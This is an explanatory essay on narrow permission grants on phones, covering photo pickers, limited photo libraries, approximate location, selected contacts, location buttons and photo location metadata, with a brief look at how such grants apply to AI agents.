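# Resource-Scoped Permission Grants: Photo Pickers, Approximate Location, Selected Contacts and Files, and AI Agents

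## What a permission grant covers, and how phones began to narrow it

A permission is a rule in an operating system, browser or online service that determines whether a program may use a protected resource, such as the camera, the address book or the user's location. For the first decade or so of smartphones, these rules mostly covered whole categories, so an app could read every photo or none. Apple and Google have since added narrower options that let an app have particular photos or contacts, or an approximate location. These options are resource-scoped grants, which give access only to specific items, fields or folders, or to less detailed data.

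A user who adds a profile picture to a messaging account needs to share only one photo. Before iOS 14, an iPhone app would usually request access to the photo library, and the user could tap Don't Allow or OK. Monstarlab's *Privacy for Photos Access* (2020) points out that OK exposed the entire library, even when the feature needed very little of it. Apple's 2020 developer talk on the Limited Photos Library said that some personal libraries had reached hundreds of thousands of items, and it called the profile picture a "prime example" of a feature that needs no library access.

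Suder (2020) notes in *Photo library changes in iOS 14* that Apple had long offered app developers a narrower option, a selection screen that passed along a single chosen photo. Few popular apps used it. Most asked for full read and write access, and a user who objected could only refuse and go without the picture. Photos also contain the location where the user took them, so the library is a partial record of the owner's movements.

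### Isolation, prompts and least privilege

An app has to ask for photos because phones isolate apps from one another. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes how traditional desktop systems instead treated a program as if it were the user, so installing it was enough to give it access to the user's files. Android gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps them apart. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app that tries to read another app's data and fails because its user ID lacks the privilege. iPhones also isolate apps. Each app has its own home directory and, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, can reach information beyond its own only through services that the system provides.

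Isolation leaves an app with its own files and the basic resources it needs to run: processor time, memory, disk space, the display and, in Roesner and colleagues' scheme, the network. They class everything else as owned by the user, including devices and sensors such as the microphone and GPS, powers such as wiping the phone, and content such as photos and documents. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* gives a similar list, which includes calendars, contacts, reminders and speech recognition, and says that users can inspect and revoke an app's access in Settings. Because an app has network access by default, it can usually send anything it can read somewhere else.

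Apps usually get access to these protected resources through a permission prompt. Early Android showed a list of permissions, called a manifest, at installation, and a user who accepted it gave the app permanent access. iOS asked when an app first tried to use the resource. Roesner and colleagues criticised both approaches. Users paid little attention to manifests and understood little of them, and the manifest appeared before the user had any task in mind. A prompt at first use is better timed, but it seems unnecessary to someone who already intends to share the data, and unnecessary prompts teach people to ignore prompts. Neither criticism quite covers the profile picture example, where even a user who carefully read and fully understood the photo prompt could not grant access to just one photo.

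*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a principle for judging such cases called least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A narrow privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. In the messaging example, a narrow privilege would mean that a bug in the app or a break-in at the company that runs it could expose one photo instead of all of them.

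Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a system should deny access by default and then identify the conditions under which it permits some. Isolated apps start from that default, but phones had no way to grant them just a little access. The 1975 paper compares information under uniform protection to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. The photo library was protected this way, and the only permission the system could grant covered every photo in it.

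Miller, Yee and Shapiro made a stricter version of this argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They wrote that least privilege requires limiting access to as few resources as possible, and to as small a piece of software as possible. A system that controls only a fixed list of resources cannot do this, because files are created and deleted while the list stays the same. Their example is a permission flag from POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems, that lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. A "read photos" permission has the same defect, since even a careful user or a well-meaning developer could not limit it to a single photo.

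The same 1975 paper also gives a reason not to push least privilege too far. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for protection that people can apply routinely and without effort, and warned that users make errors when they must translate what they want into a very different language of rules. A settings page with a switch for every photo would satisfy least privilege, but nobody would use it. Much of the later design work went into system pickers, which are selection screens that the operating system runs outside the app, because the user was going to choose a photo anyway.

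### The five parts of a grant

A permission is a rule that controls access, and a grant is a decision to allow a particular program that access. A full description of a grant must specify which program receives access, which operation it may perform, on which items, at what level of detail, and for how long. The table lists these details for three common cases.

| Part of the grant | Full photo library | One picked photo | Approximate location |
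|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The messaging app | The messaging app | A weather app |
| Operation | Read and write | Read | Read |
| Items | Nearly every photo and video, including later ones | The chosen photo | The phone's position |
| Level of detail | Full images, plus data such as which are favourites | The full image | On Android, an area of about 3 square kilometres |
| Duration | Until the user revokes it | The current use, though the app can keep a copy | Once, while the app is in use, or always |

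Resource-scoped grants can limit how many items an app can access, how much detail it gets about each, or both. Picking one photo mainly limits the items. Approximate location limits only the detail, since a phone has just one position to report. Sharing one friend's phone number without the postal address limits both, because the app has access to fewer people and to less information about each of them.

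None of the parts of a permission grant is new. Saltzer and Schroeder separated reading a file from writing to it. They also imagined one owner who limits detail by letting others see only the average of the values in a file, and another who permits access only on weekdays between nine and four. The choice of operation matters on phones too. Apple's photo system has an add-only level for apps that save pictures and never need to look at any, and this restricts such an app better than limiting it to selected photos would.

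Duration is a separate choice that users can combine with any of the others. The design by Roesner and colleagues allows one-time, session and permanent grants of the same resource. According to a study of 72 apps, *Approximate vs. precise location in popular location-based services* (2024), both iOS and Android let users allow location access once, while the app is in use, always or never, and also let them choose between a precise and an approximate position. A user might reasonably give a weather app permanent access to an approximate position, and give a taxi app the precise position for a single ride.

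The two kinds of narrowing also arrived at different times. Suder recalls that iOS 11 required apps to accept location access limited to the time they were in use, and that iOS 13 added "Allow Once". Both changes shortened the grant but left the position exact. More recently, Google's *Android 17 is Here* (2026) describes a location button, drawn by the system inside an app, that gives the app the precise position for the current session only. Limited photo access instead covers a small set of items, which the app can keep reading until the user changes the selection. These grants don't fit on one scale from narrow to wide, because one exact reading taken at night can reveal a home address, and a year of approximate readings can reveal every trip out of town.

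### Two meanings of "capability"

Documentation for developers often calls a broad permission a capability. Microsoft's *App capability declarations*, for instance, describes one named picturesLibrary, which lets a Windows app list and open every file in the user's Pictures library without action by the user. Microsoft tells developers to declare it only where the file picker is not enough. The POSIX flags that Miller and colleagues criticised are also called capabilities.

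Security researchers use "capability" to mean nearly the opposite. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" whose holder may access the object named in it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University credits the term to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966, and explains that a capability refers to an object and carries a specific set of permitted actions, such as reading or writing.

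The two senses of "capability" differ in how access works as well as in how much they cover. An app with picturesLibrary can name any file in the library, and the system checks only that the app has the general permission. Miller and colleagues stress that a capability in the research sense both points to an object and authorises access to it. In the designs they favour, a program that holds no token for a file cannot refer to that file in a request. Picking a profile photo resembles the research sense, because the app receives a reference to that photo and nothing it could use to request another. From here on, "category-wide permission" means the broad sense.

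### A short timeline

- Before 2012, research systems: a file dialog becomes a grant. Roesner and colleagues point to earlier work in which an application could open only the files its user had selected. Two systems in this tradition are CapDesk and Polaris, which Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* credits to the programmer Marc Stiegler.
- 2019, Android 10: under "scoped storage", apps lose direct access to shared folders such as the one that holds camera pictures. Android Open Source Project documents a temporary opt-out for developers.
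- 2020, iOS 14: Apple adds the answer "Select Photos" to the photo prompt, and lets users give individual apps an approximate location.
- 2021, Android 12: Google brings in the same choice of location detail for each app.
- 2022, Android 13: Google introduces a system photo picker and splits the old storage permission into separate ones for images, video and audio.
- 2023, Android 14: a user can answer an app's request for the photo library with a selection of photos.
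- 2024, iOS 18: Apple lets users share selected contacts instead of the whole address book. The news site Android Authority later presented Google's plans for a contact picker as following Apple's change.
- 2026, Android 17: in a release that McCullough, a Google vice-president, announced on 16 June, Google adds a picker that hands over chosen fields of chosen contacts, along with the location button for single sessions.

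Most of these changes reached users years after the research systems had shown the idea could work, and contacts came well after photos. The iOS 14 change stands out because Apple applied limited photo access to every app that used its photo interface, including apps already on sale. The user's choice therefore no longer depended on the developer's cooperation.

### The next kind of program

Android 17 also expanded AppFunctions, a feature that opens apps to agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file or sending an email. Through AppFunctions, an Android app can offer its own functions as tools, and an assistant such as Google's Gemini can find and run them with direct access to the data the app keeps on the phone. At the June release, Google was still testing the Gemini connection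 with a small group.

Google's app store rules still let some apps request the whole address book instead of using the new picker. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* tells developers to do this only where the picker is not enough, and requires them to declare what they need the access for. One use they can select on the form is "personal assistants", which Google describes as AI-driven agents that need deep access to contacts to act on commands such as "call them at". Selecting a use does not guarantee approval. The user with the profile picture knew which photo the task needed before the app received anything, but someone who asks an agent to rearrange a trip or chase an unpaid invoice may not know which messages, contacts and files the work will involve. It is therefore unclear whether the narrowing that phones apply to apps can work for agents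 as well.

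## Selecting an item as the act of granting access

Someone who picks a profile photo has already decided which photo the app should have. If the operating system draws the selection screen, it can treat that choice as permission and give the app only the chosen photo. A separate permission prompt would make the user repeat the decision. An app that draws its own selection screen needs access to the whole library to display it, so the user's choice doesn't limit which photos the app can read.

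### The powerbox

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains the idea with two Unix commands that copy a file. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell, the program that reads typed commands, passes the two file names to cp as text. The cp program finds and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. When the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes cat direct access to them. The cat program could do this job with only the right to read one file and write the other, although Unix in fact runs both programs with all of the user's access. The user types the same two file names either way, and the commands differ only in which program uses those names to open the files.

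A file dialog can do the shell's part of this work. *Access Control (v0.1)* (Laurie, 2009) uses the example of a word processor. On a conventional system, the user picks a document in the File/Open dialog, and the dialog returns the document's name. The word processor then asks the operating system to open the file with that name, and the system checks only whether the user has the right to open it. The word processor could open a different file instead, or never show the dialog. In Laurie's alternative, the word processor starts with no access to the user's files and can only call up a dialog that belongs to the system. When the user picks a document, the dialog returns a capability, in the researchers' sense, to read that document. The user sees the same screens in both versions.

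Researchers call this kind of dialog a powerbox, and both CapDesk and Polaris had one. CapDesk was an experimental desktop for programs written for it, while Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, worked with ordinary Windows programs such as Excel. Polaris ran each program in a separate user account that began with almost no access. Double-clicking a spreadsheet, or selecting it in the open dialog, let Excel edit that one file. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros on, although macros were a common way for documents to carry viruses.

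The same paper explains why two earlier approaches failed. A fixed list of rights set at launch is always wrong, because a program's needs change as it runs. Adding rights one at a time through security dialogs interrupts the user so often that the system becomes unusable. A developer building powerboxes for Linux noted in a mailing-list post, *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, that the pattern needs no dialogs asking whether an app may open a particular file, and doubted that such dialogs provide usable security.

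The powerbox dialog must itself be able to reach every file. CapDesk therefore needed all of the user's access, so a flaw in it exposed everything. The protection also didn't extend inside ordinary programs. Once Excel had access to a spreadsheet, any component or macro inside Excel could overwrite it.

### From files to cameras and clipboards

CapDesk and Polaris applied the idea only to files. Roesner and colleagues extended it to everything they classed as owned by the user, including the camera, the clipboard and the phone's location, and called the result user-driven access control. They wanted users to grant access during the task that needs it, rather than through a manifest at installation, and without being interrupted by a prompt. They also wanted the system to follow least privilege, which most earlier systems did not.

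Roesner and colleagues argued that existing systems had to ask users for permission because they could not determine what a tap inside an app meant. When an app drew its own camera button, the system registered only a touch on the screen. They therefore had the system supply the button. Each type of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that controls all access to it. The monitor provides access control gadgets, which are buttons and other controls that apps can place in their own layouts. When the user taps a camera gadget, the kernel notifies the camera's monitor which app contains it, and the monitor takes a picture and has the kernel deliver it to that app.

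The app in this example never operates the camera, because if it received the right to take one picture, it could save that right until the phone was pointing at something else. For ongoing uses such as navigation, the monitor records a session grant, and the app can request the location directly until the user ends the session or closes the app. The kernel also recognises some keystrokes and gestures as grants, so pressing Ctrl-V gives the current app the contents of the clipboard.

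Some tasks, such as taking a photo tagged with its location, need two resources. The design has combined gadgets for these tasks, but only from a fixed list. Without this limit, an app that needed the camera could offer a single button that granted access to the camera, contacts, microphone and everything else.

Their version of the file picker also reduces the risk that CapDesk had concentrated in one program. The selection screen contains a separate panel for each app that stores content, such as Dropbox, and the kernel moves the chosen item straight from that app to the one that requested it, so the picker never gains access to the item. The team wrote about 2,500 lines of code to build all this into ServiceOS, a research system, and about 145 more lines to adapt Microsoft Word to use several gadgets.

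### What makes a tap a valid grant

The attacker in this design is an untrusted app with full network access, running on a kernel that works correctly. Roesner and colleagues sort the threats by "when", "who" and "what". An app might use a resource at a moment the user did not intend, an app other than the one the user meant might get access, or an app might pass along content the user did not specify, such as a malicious or private file.

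Most of the conditions on a gadget deal with the first two threats. Display isolation means that the app containing a gadget cannot change the gadget's pixels. Complete visibility means that the gadget is opaque, and that the kernel greys it out and disables it if anything covers any part of it. Without this rule, an app could reverse the meaning of the copy and paste buttons by laying false labels over them. A gadget must also stay fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds before it becomes active. This prevents a form of clickjacking in which a button appears under the user's finger just before an expected tap.

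The input must also be authentic, so the kernel accepts it only from physical devices such as the touchscreen and keyboard. This prevents an app from pressing a gadget itself. The kernel must then identify the right app, which is harder when one app contains another. An advertisement styled like the news page around it could show a location gadget, and a reader might tap it thinking the newspaper was asking. So by default, only the outermost app can show working gadgets, though it can extend that right to the apps inside it.

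Developers want buttons that suit their apps. Roesner and colleagues give the examples "search nearby", "find deals" and "check in here", which one standard location gadget would not cover. But an app with complete control over the gadget's appearance could disguise it as something harmless. The team considered a single fixed design, a limited set of colours and sizes, and a review process for custom designs. In the 100 Android apps they examined, 73% of the controls tied to these resources differed from a common form only in colour or size, so the limited set would have been enough for most controls.

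Roesner and colleagues also tested a design in which the system controls only part of the display. It was a version of an earlier research system, the EROS Trusted Window System, which let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons and relied on text beside the cursor to show what a button really did. Of the 139 people in their first survey, 61% did not notice the cursor text, and only 44% of those who did reported seeing it conflict with a button. Attacks succeeded in 87% of trials. Telling about half the participants about the cursor text beforehand made no significant difference. This is strong evidence for having the system draw the whole button, because the test measured what people did when someone tried to deceive them.

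### The evidence for user-driven access control

To estimate the security benefit, Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Most were memory errors, failures to check input and ways around the browser's isolation, which gadgets do not address. Another 70 involved access to resources that the user owns. The team judged that its design would eliminate 61 of these: 36 of the 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of the 26 in Firefox (96%). Those 61 are slightly less than a tenth of the full list. The judgements also come from classifying bug reports, which is weaker evidence than attacks on the prototype would have been.

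The design did best against faked or misdirected input, where it covered all 12 known bugs. It did worst against attacks in which the user moves malicious content between apps, for example by copying and pasting it, and would have stopped one of the eight known attacks of this kind.

The team studied how often Android apps need a resource without any user action to prompt it. They went through the menus of the 50 top paid and 50 top free apps from November 2011 and recorded 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and text messages.

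| What the access was for | Number of accesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A direct response to a user action | 89 | 62% |
| Something a schedule could trigger | 11 | 8% |
| A function that needs permanent access | 12 | 8% |
| Purposes outside the app's main function, such as advertising | 11 | 8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 14% |

Android at the time made all these grants permanent, but 91 of the 100 apps needed access only in response to a user action. Of the other nine, three could have used scheduled access, and a fourth only displayed content that another app could have displayed for it. That left five apps that needed permanent access, and Roesner and colleagues concluded that the other 95% could run with least privilege. The figure appears to assume that the 20 unexplained accesses were unnecessary. All 11 accesses in the advertising row were to location, so some developers would have lost income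 with gadgets even where their apps worked as before.

Two online surveys tested whether the design matches what people expect. In the first, with 139 participants, just over 40% believed that an app can read the clipboard only when the user pastes. User-driven access control would enforce this rule, which the systems of the day did not. The second survey showed 186 people screenshots of real Android apps and asked when each app could use a resource, and when it should be able to. For the camera and text messages, most people thought an app could not use the resource before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to.

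Location was an exception. Most participants believed that apps could read their location without a button press. Most also thought this was wrong, but they minded it significantly less than unwanted use of the camera or text messages. The researchers suggest that people may understand the consequences of a secret photo better than those of secret location access.

These surveys support the claim that people already connect pressing a button with granting access. They are weaker evidence that gadgets would work well in practice, because participants judged screenshots rather than using the system. The samples were also unusual. In the second survey, 154 of the 186 participants were men.

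### Android 17's location button

Android 17 applies much of this design to location. In *Redefining Location Privacy*, Clifford and Rulhania (2026) present the location button as a tool for tasks that need a precise position only briefly, such as finding a nearby shop or tagging a social post. They argue that people decide more clearly when the choice comes at the point of action, much as Roesner and colleagues had argued for granting in context. The app sets aside space for the button, and a trusted system process draws it there. According to Android Developers' *LocationButtonSession*, this prevents tapjacking, the touchscreen form of clickjacking.

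| Condition | Gadgets in the 2012 design | Location button in Android 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws it | The resource monitor | A system process |
| Visibility | Disabled if anything covers any part | Taps have no effect unless the whole button is uncovered |
| Time on screen | At least 200 milliseconds in one place | No minimum in the developer documentation |
| Appearance | Limited choices, such as colour and size | Fixed icon and preset labels, with a choice of colours, outline, size and shape |
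| Effect of a tap | Immediate grant | Consent dialog at first, immediate grant later |
| Duration | One use, a session, a schedule or permanent | The current session |

Google added some limits that the 2012 paper did not have. According to Android Developers' *androidx.core.locationbutton*, the system disables a button less than 48 dp wide or high (dp is a unit that Android scales to the screen's pixel density). It also keeps the padding between 4 and 8 dp, so that an app cannot surround a small button with a large invisible tappable area. Google doesn't document the delay, however. If Android doesn't apply one, an app could still slide the button under a moving finger.

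The preset labels include "Use precise location", "Share precise location" and "Near my precise location", and an app can also show the icon alone. Each label identifies the data that the app will receive, but none gives a purpose such as "find deals". The app has to explain its purpose in its own text around the button, which the system has no control over.

Google's documents differ on whether a tap alone grants access. Android Developers' *LocationButtonProvider* describes a button that grants temporary access when the user taps it. Android Developers' *LocationButtonClient* adds that the first tap opens a consent dialog and that in later sessions a tap alone grants access. According to Google's user help page *Manage location permissions for apps*, the dialog appears the "first few times", after which the phone remembers whether the user allowed or denied access. In a newly installed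 app, then, the button opens an ordinary prompt, though a well-timed one. It becomes user-driven access control in the 2012 sense only after the user has agreed at least once.

On Android 16 and earlier, the app instead draws a matching button itself, and tapping it opens the standard location prompt, according to Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button*. A user cannot tell from the button's appearance which mechanism it uses.

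The grant also covers more than a single reading. Android Developers compare it to the "only this time" answer in the ordinary prompt, and Google tells users that it can last until they close the app. Someone who taps once to tag a post therefore lets the app keep reading their precise location for the rest of the session. Access through the location gadget that Roesner and colleagues built also lasted for a session, but the user could end it with the same control. Android 17 instead shows an indicator whenever a non-system app reads the location. Clifford and Rulhania write that tapping it lists those apps and lets the user change their permissions.

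An app that has the button can still ask for location in the usual way. If the developer adds a flag to the app's manifest, the app can get the precise position only through the button. Google's store rules require some apps to use it.

### Forged buttons, wrong choices and absent users

An app can draw an exact copy of a camera gadget, but tapping the copy doesn't give the app camera access, because the tap never reaches the resource monitor. Roesner and colleagues therefore gave lower priority to helping users spot forgeries. Covering a real button also fails, because both their kernel and Android 17 disable covered buttons.

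A more promising attack puts a real button in a misleading setting. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of tic-tac-toe that uses location gadgets as its circles, or a game that tells the player to press Ctrl-V to win. The system treats the player's action as permission and grants access that the player never meant to give. Roesner and colleagues conceded that gadgets might make such tricks easier than prompts do, but replied that people click through prompts anyway, and that a developer who builds such a game shows obvious malice and risks legal action. The legal argument is weak against a developer who can't be identified. Android's consent dialog would interrupt the tic-tac-toe player at the first circle, but an app that already had consent from its use as an honest store finder could later put the same button in a game.

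A system picker has a similar limit. It ensures that the app receives only the file the user selected, but not that the app had a good reason to ask for it. An expenses app that requests a passport scan will get one if the user believes the app's explanation.

The 2012 paper excludes two related problems. One is users mistaking a malicious app for a legitimate one, such as a fake Facebook app that asks for the camera. The other is the whole "what" threat, which covers both harmful content and content the user did not choose. This explains the poor result on copied and pasted attacks. Tricks like the tic-tac-toe game were in scope, and Roesner and colleagues listed them as a remaining way to gain unauthorised access.

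The team also considered apps that need data when the user isn't there to tap. Some of these run on a schedule, such as an app that backs up files every 12 hours or texts a rent reminder each month. The team proposed a schedule gadget for them, which lets the user set a time or place and allows access only under that condition. Their second survey suggests that people already expect something like this. Participants read about an app that sends a text after a missed call, and 62% wrongly believed that the app could send texts only in that situation, while 74% thought it should work that way.

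Some apps need access at times that can't be scheduled in advance. An app that replaces the phone's text messaging has to react whenever a message arrives, and a game might post a score whenever the player sets a record. Such apps would have to request permanent access, which the design discourages with extra confirmation prompts and closer review by app stores. Roesner and colleagues considered this burden acceptable because they had found only five such apps in a hundred. The proportion would be much higher among programs meant to run unattended, including many agents.

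Laurie describes a way to grant access without involving the user. Bitfrost, the security system of the One Laptop per Child computer, allows combinations of rights that are harmless together. A program may read files or use the network, but not both. This works for a photo editor or a weather display, but not for an online backup program, which needs both.

Email programs have the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues considered them the worst case among everyday software because even a minimal email program needs a dangerous mixture of rights. Users can select an attachment by opening it, but they don't select the mail server each time they send a message. In Miller and colleagues' design, the user grants the connection to the server once, in the program's settings, and it stays in force.

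## Photo pickers and limited photo libraries

Like the email program in Miller and colleagues' design, a phone app can get access to photos through a new choice by the user each time or through a grant that stays in force. The two are easy to confuse because the user chooses from a grid of pictures in both. A photo picker gives the app the chosen photos without requiring permission for the library. Under limited access, the app has a library permission but can see only the photos the user has selected.

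### Apple's picker

PHPicker is the photo picker that Apple introduced in iOS 14. An app sets a few options, such as how many items the user may choose (one by default) and whether to show only videos, and then opens the picker, which looks like part of the app. Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker* explains that the picker runs in a separate process and that the system draws it on top of the app. The app can't read what the picker displays or take screenshots of it, so the user can browse the whole library without giving the app access to it.

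When the user confirms the selection, the app receives a result for each chosen item. Each result contains an item provider, an object from which the app can load the image. It can also include the photo's library identifier, but an app without library permission can't use it to fetch anything.

In iOS 15, Apple let apps open the picker with some photos already ticked, so that people could add to an earlier selection. An app could otherwise abuse this by ticking extra photos and relying on the user to tap Add without looking. Apple's *Improve access to Photos in your app* (2021) explains that the picker prevents this by returning only an identifier, with no image data, for any photo the app ticked. To show that photo, the app must use the data it received when the user first picked it.

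The same talk tells developers that they can discard a photo once the user has deselected it. The app already has the image, so the developer decides whether to discard it, and access through PHPicker has no guaranteed end.

Apple says its older picker had needed no permission since iOS 11. However, it lacked search and didn't let people choose several photos at once, which Apple says developers had often requested. This probably helps explain why so many developers built their own galleries and asked for access to the whole library.

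Apple's *Embed the Photos Picker in your app* (2023) describes an iOS 17 picker that sits inside the app's own layout and can shrink to a single row of pictures. A developer can hide the Add button and have the app receive each photo as soon as the user taps it. The tap then grants access, as in user-driven access control, but an accidental tap also shares a photo immediately. According to Apple's *PHPickerViewController*, the picker ignores touches whenever an app makes it even slightly transparent, a safeguard similar to the visibility rule that Roesner and colleagues proposed for gadgets.

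### Android's picker

Google's picker, introduced in Android 13, works in much the same way. An app opens the picker and gets back a URI, an address for the chosen item, as Android Developers' *Photo picker* shows. Esper, which makes software for managing Android devices, notes that an app needs both a file's location and permission to access it. The picker supplies both together, like a capability in the researchers' sense.

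A change to Android's code, *Allow apps to take persistable URI grants on picker URIs* (Ezeozue, 2022), lets an app keep its access to a picked item after the app or the phone restarts.

Android has an embedded version too. The app sets aside space on its screen, and code from the Android Open Source Project shows that the picker's own process draws the contents. Android Developers' *Embedded photo picker* explains that the app stays active while the user browses photos on the phone and in their cloud library. Selecting a photo grants the app access to its URI, and deselecting it revokes that access. Revocation works only if the app hasn't already copied the image. The embedded picker needs Android 14 with a sufficiently recent system update, and other phones can use the full-screen version.

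### The limited library on iPhones

An app that needs to browse the photo library directly uses PhotoKit, Apple's programming interface for photos, and has to ask the user for permission. If the user chooses "Select Photos", the app gets limited access. Apple's *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app* (2020) describes the selection as a filter on everything the app requests through PhotoKit. In the talk's demonstration, an app not updated for iOS 14 tries to show the library but displays only the selected photos, and its favourites view lists only the favourites among them.

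An app with limited access automatically gets access to pictures it saves to the library, but it can't access albums that other people share through iCloud. In iOS 14, it also couldn't create or open ordinary albums, which broke apps that kept their pictures in their own albums. Apple fixed this in iOS 15.

The user can change the subset at any time in Settings. The system also prompts the user to change it the first time the app requests photos in each run. A developer can add a button that opens the system's selection screen. Apple's *presentLimitedLibraryPicker(from:)* explains how to do this and how to turn off the automatic prompt. The app receives a notification when the subset changes, and since iOS 15 it can also find out which photos the user has just added, so a journal app, for example, can put them straight into a new entry.

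An app can check whether its access is limited, and *PHAuthorizationStatus.limited* defines the status it receives if so. To keep existing apps working, Apple made the older version of this check return "authorized" for both full and limited access. This also helped privacy, because an app that used the older check could not directly detect limited access and demand more. An app that uses the newer check can respond to limited access by offering an "add photos" button or by pressuring the user for the full library.

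An app with limited access can also open PHPicker, which shows the entire library instead of just the subset. Choosing a photo there doesn't add it to the subset. In the Apple forum thread *PHPickerViewController in limited library mode*, a developer complained that photos picked from outside the subset failed to load. The only workaround the developer found was to open the second selection screen and make people "pick the same photo(s) twice".

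### Selected photos on Android 14

Google's equivalent is called Selected Photos Access. An app searches the phone's media index as usual but finds only the items the user selected, according to Android Developers' guide to granting partial access to photos and videos, *फ़ोटो और वीडियो का कुछ ऐक्सेस देना*.

The app can tell from the permissions it holds whether its access is full or partial. The ordinary permission for images or video gives full access to that type of media. If the app holds only a newer permission, READ_MEDIA_VISUAL_USER_SELECTED, its access is partial. To let the user change the selection, the app requests permission again and the system reopens the selection dialog. The user can also change the app's access in Settings while the app is running.

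Apps built for Android 14 that don't declare the newer permission run in a compatibility mode. The system gives them the ordinary permissions for the current session, but they can reach only the selected items. A permission check therefore indicates full access, as the older check on iPhones does. The system withdraws these permissions some time after the app moves to the background or the user closes it.

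Google warns developers that access to selected photos "expires eventually", even outside compatibility mode, but doesn't say when. An iPhone app can keep reading the photos a user selected until the user changes the selection. Android therefore puts a stricter time limit on access, but someone who regularly uses the same few photos in an app may have to select them again.

Android's version also reached fewer apps at first. Apple had included apps already on sale, while Google applied limited access automatically only to apps built for Android 14 or later. Apps that had full access before the phone upgraded to Android 14 kept it. By contrast, Apple's *What's new in privacy* (2023) explains that in iOS 17, apps with existing calendar access could only add events and had to ask again before they could read any.

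### An example with 10,000 photos

Suppose someone with 10,000 photos wants to post three of them in a social app today and a fourth next week, and takes 50 more pictures in between. The table compares the three kinds of access on an iPhone.

| | Full access | Limited access | Picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps today | Allow access to the library, then choose three photos in the app | Tap "Select Photos", choose three, then usually choose them again in the app | Choose three photos in the picker |
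| Photos available to the app today | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Steps next week | Choose the fourth photo in the app | Add the fourth photo to the subset, then usually choose it in the app | Choose the fourth photo in the picker |
| Photos available to the app next week | 10,050 | 4 | 4, if the app kept the first three |

Full access exposes about 2,500 times as many photos as the user wanted to post. It saves no effort compared with the picker, which avoids the permission prompt on the first day. Limited access protects the library about as well as the picker does, but takes the most steps.

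The picker is the best of the three for this task, but the developer decides whether an app uses it. If an app requires its own gallery, the user can choose only full access, limited access or none, and limited access is the best protection available without the developer's help. Limited access also suits apps that return to the same photos repeatedly, such as a journal or a photo frame.

iDrop News' *Photos Privacy Improvements* says that before iOS 17, people had to go into Settings to add photos to the selection an app could see. Apple's automatic prompt already existed, so this was strictly true only of apps that had turned it off without adding their own button. In iOS 17, according to iDrop News, a prompt appears when the user tries to share new photos.

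The numbers in the table cover only what an app can read at a given moment, not what it has already copied. If the user allows full access today and switches to limited access tomorrow, the app may already have uploaded all 10,000 photos. It is therefore much safer to start with a narrow grant and widen it later than to start with a wide one and narrow it.

### Location and time inside a photo

Phones usually save details with each photo in a format called EXIF, including the time, the camera settings and often the exact coordinates. A few pictures taken at home, perhaps of a pet or something for sale, can be enough to reveal the owner's address. A user who shares only three photos may therefore give away precise location data without seeing a location prompt.

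Apple's picker includes a photo's location by default. Since iOS 17, people have been able to remove it through an Options menu, but the menu doesn't appear in apps that use the older picker or have access to the full library. MacRumors notes that permission to read photos on an iPhone also covers associated data such as location and depth, so granting it can reveal where the user has been even if they have denied the app access to the phone's current location.

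Android's picker, by contrast, removes the coordinates by default. Sharkey's *Redact location Exif tags when no permission* describes a separate Android restriction, which hides location data from apps with a library permission unless they also hold the ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission. The change exempts files that the app created. It hides only the location, so an app can still read when the user took a picture.

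Android Authority's *Google is working to add more granular privacy controls to Android's Photo* (2026) reports that some developers began to complain about the removal of location data soon after the picker appeared, and that in 2022 Google said it would consider an option to keep the data. One commenter on the Google Issue Tracker listed mushroom picking and maps of holiday photos among the affected uses, and asked why the picker ignored a permission that existed for this purpose. The complaint exposed a flaw in the incentives, since an app could get a photo's location by asking for the whole library but not by using the more private picker.

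Google addressed this in August 2026. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026) describes a new version of the picker that shows the prompt "Include location info?" when someone selects photos. *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app to support Android's new* (2026), also from Android Authority, reports that the image editor Snapseed was the first app to adopt it. The picker saves the answer for each app and shows a button for changing it. This avoids repeated prompts, but it applies one decision to photos of very different sensitivity. Someone who agrees while editing a holiday photo will also give that app the coordinates of a later photo taken at home, unless they notice the button.

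None of this protects a photo that the user sends by another route. *Android отправляет вашу геолокацию вместе с фото. Проверьте один переключатель* (2026), a Russian-language article from AndroidInsider.ru, summarises a test in which an Android Police writer sent photos from a phone in several ways. When the writer used the Share button in a gallery app, the picker was not involved, and the gallery and the receiving app determined what happened to the coordinates.

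- Samsung's gallery included the location by default and switched the setting back on for each new share.
- Google Messages passed on the coordinates of a photo sent from the gallery, but not of one attached inside the chat.
- Gmail kept the coordinates in a draft, which it synchronised with the user's account, but sent emails arrived without them.
- Links from Google Photos also arrived without coordinates.

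One person's test on one phone shows that the same photo can arrive with or without location data depending on which button the sender used, but it can't show how common these leaks are. A more reliable fix is to deny the camera app access to location, which both Android and iOS allow. Photos taken after that contain no coordinates, but older photos still do, and the owner can't sort the new ones by place.

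The picture itself can also show things the user didn't mean to share, such as a street sign or a document on a desk. *These Android Photo Picker features could be good news for app devs* (Gangwar, 2026) describes code found in a test version of Android 17 for cropping a photo in the picker before sharing it. If Google releases this feature, a user could grant access to only part of a photo.

### Galleries that look alike

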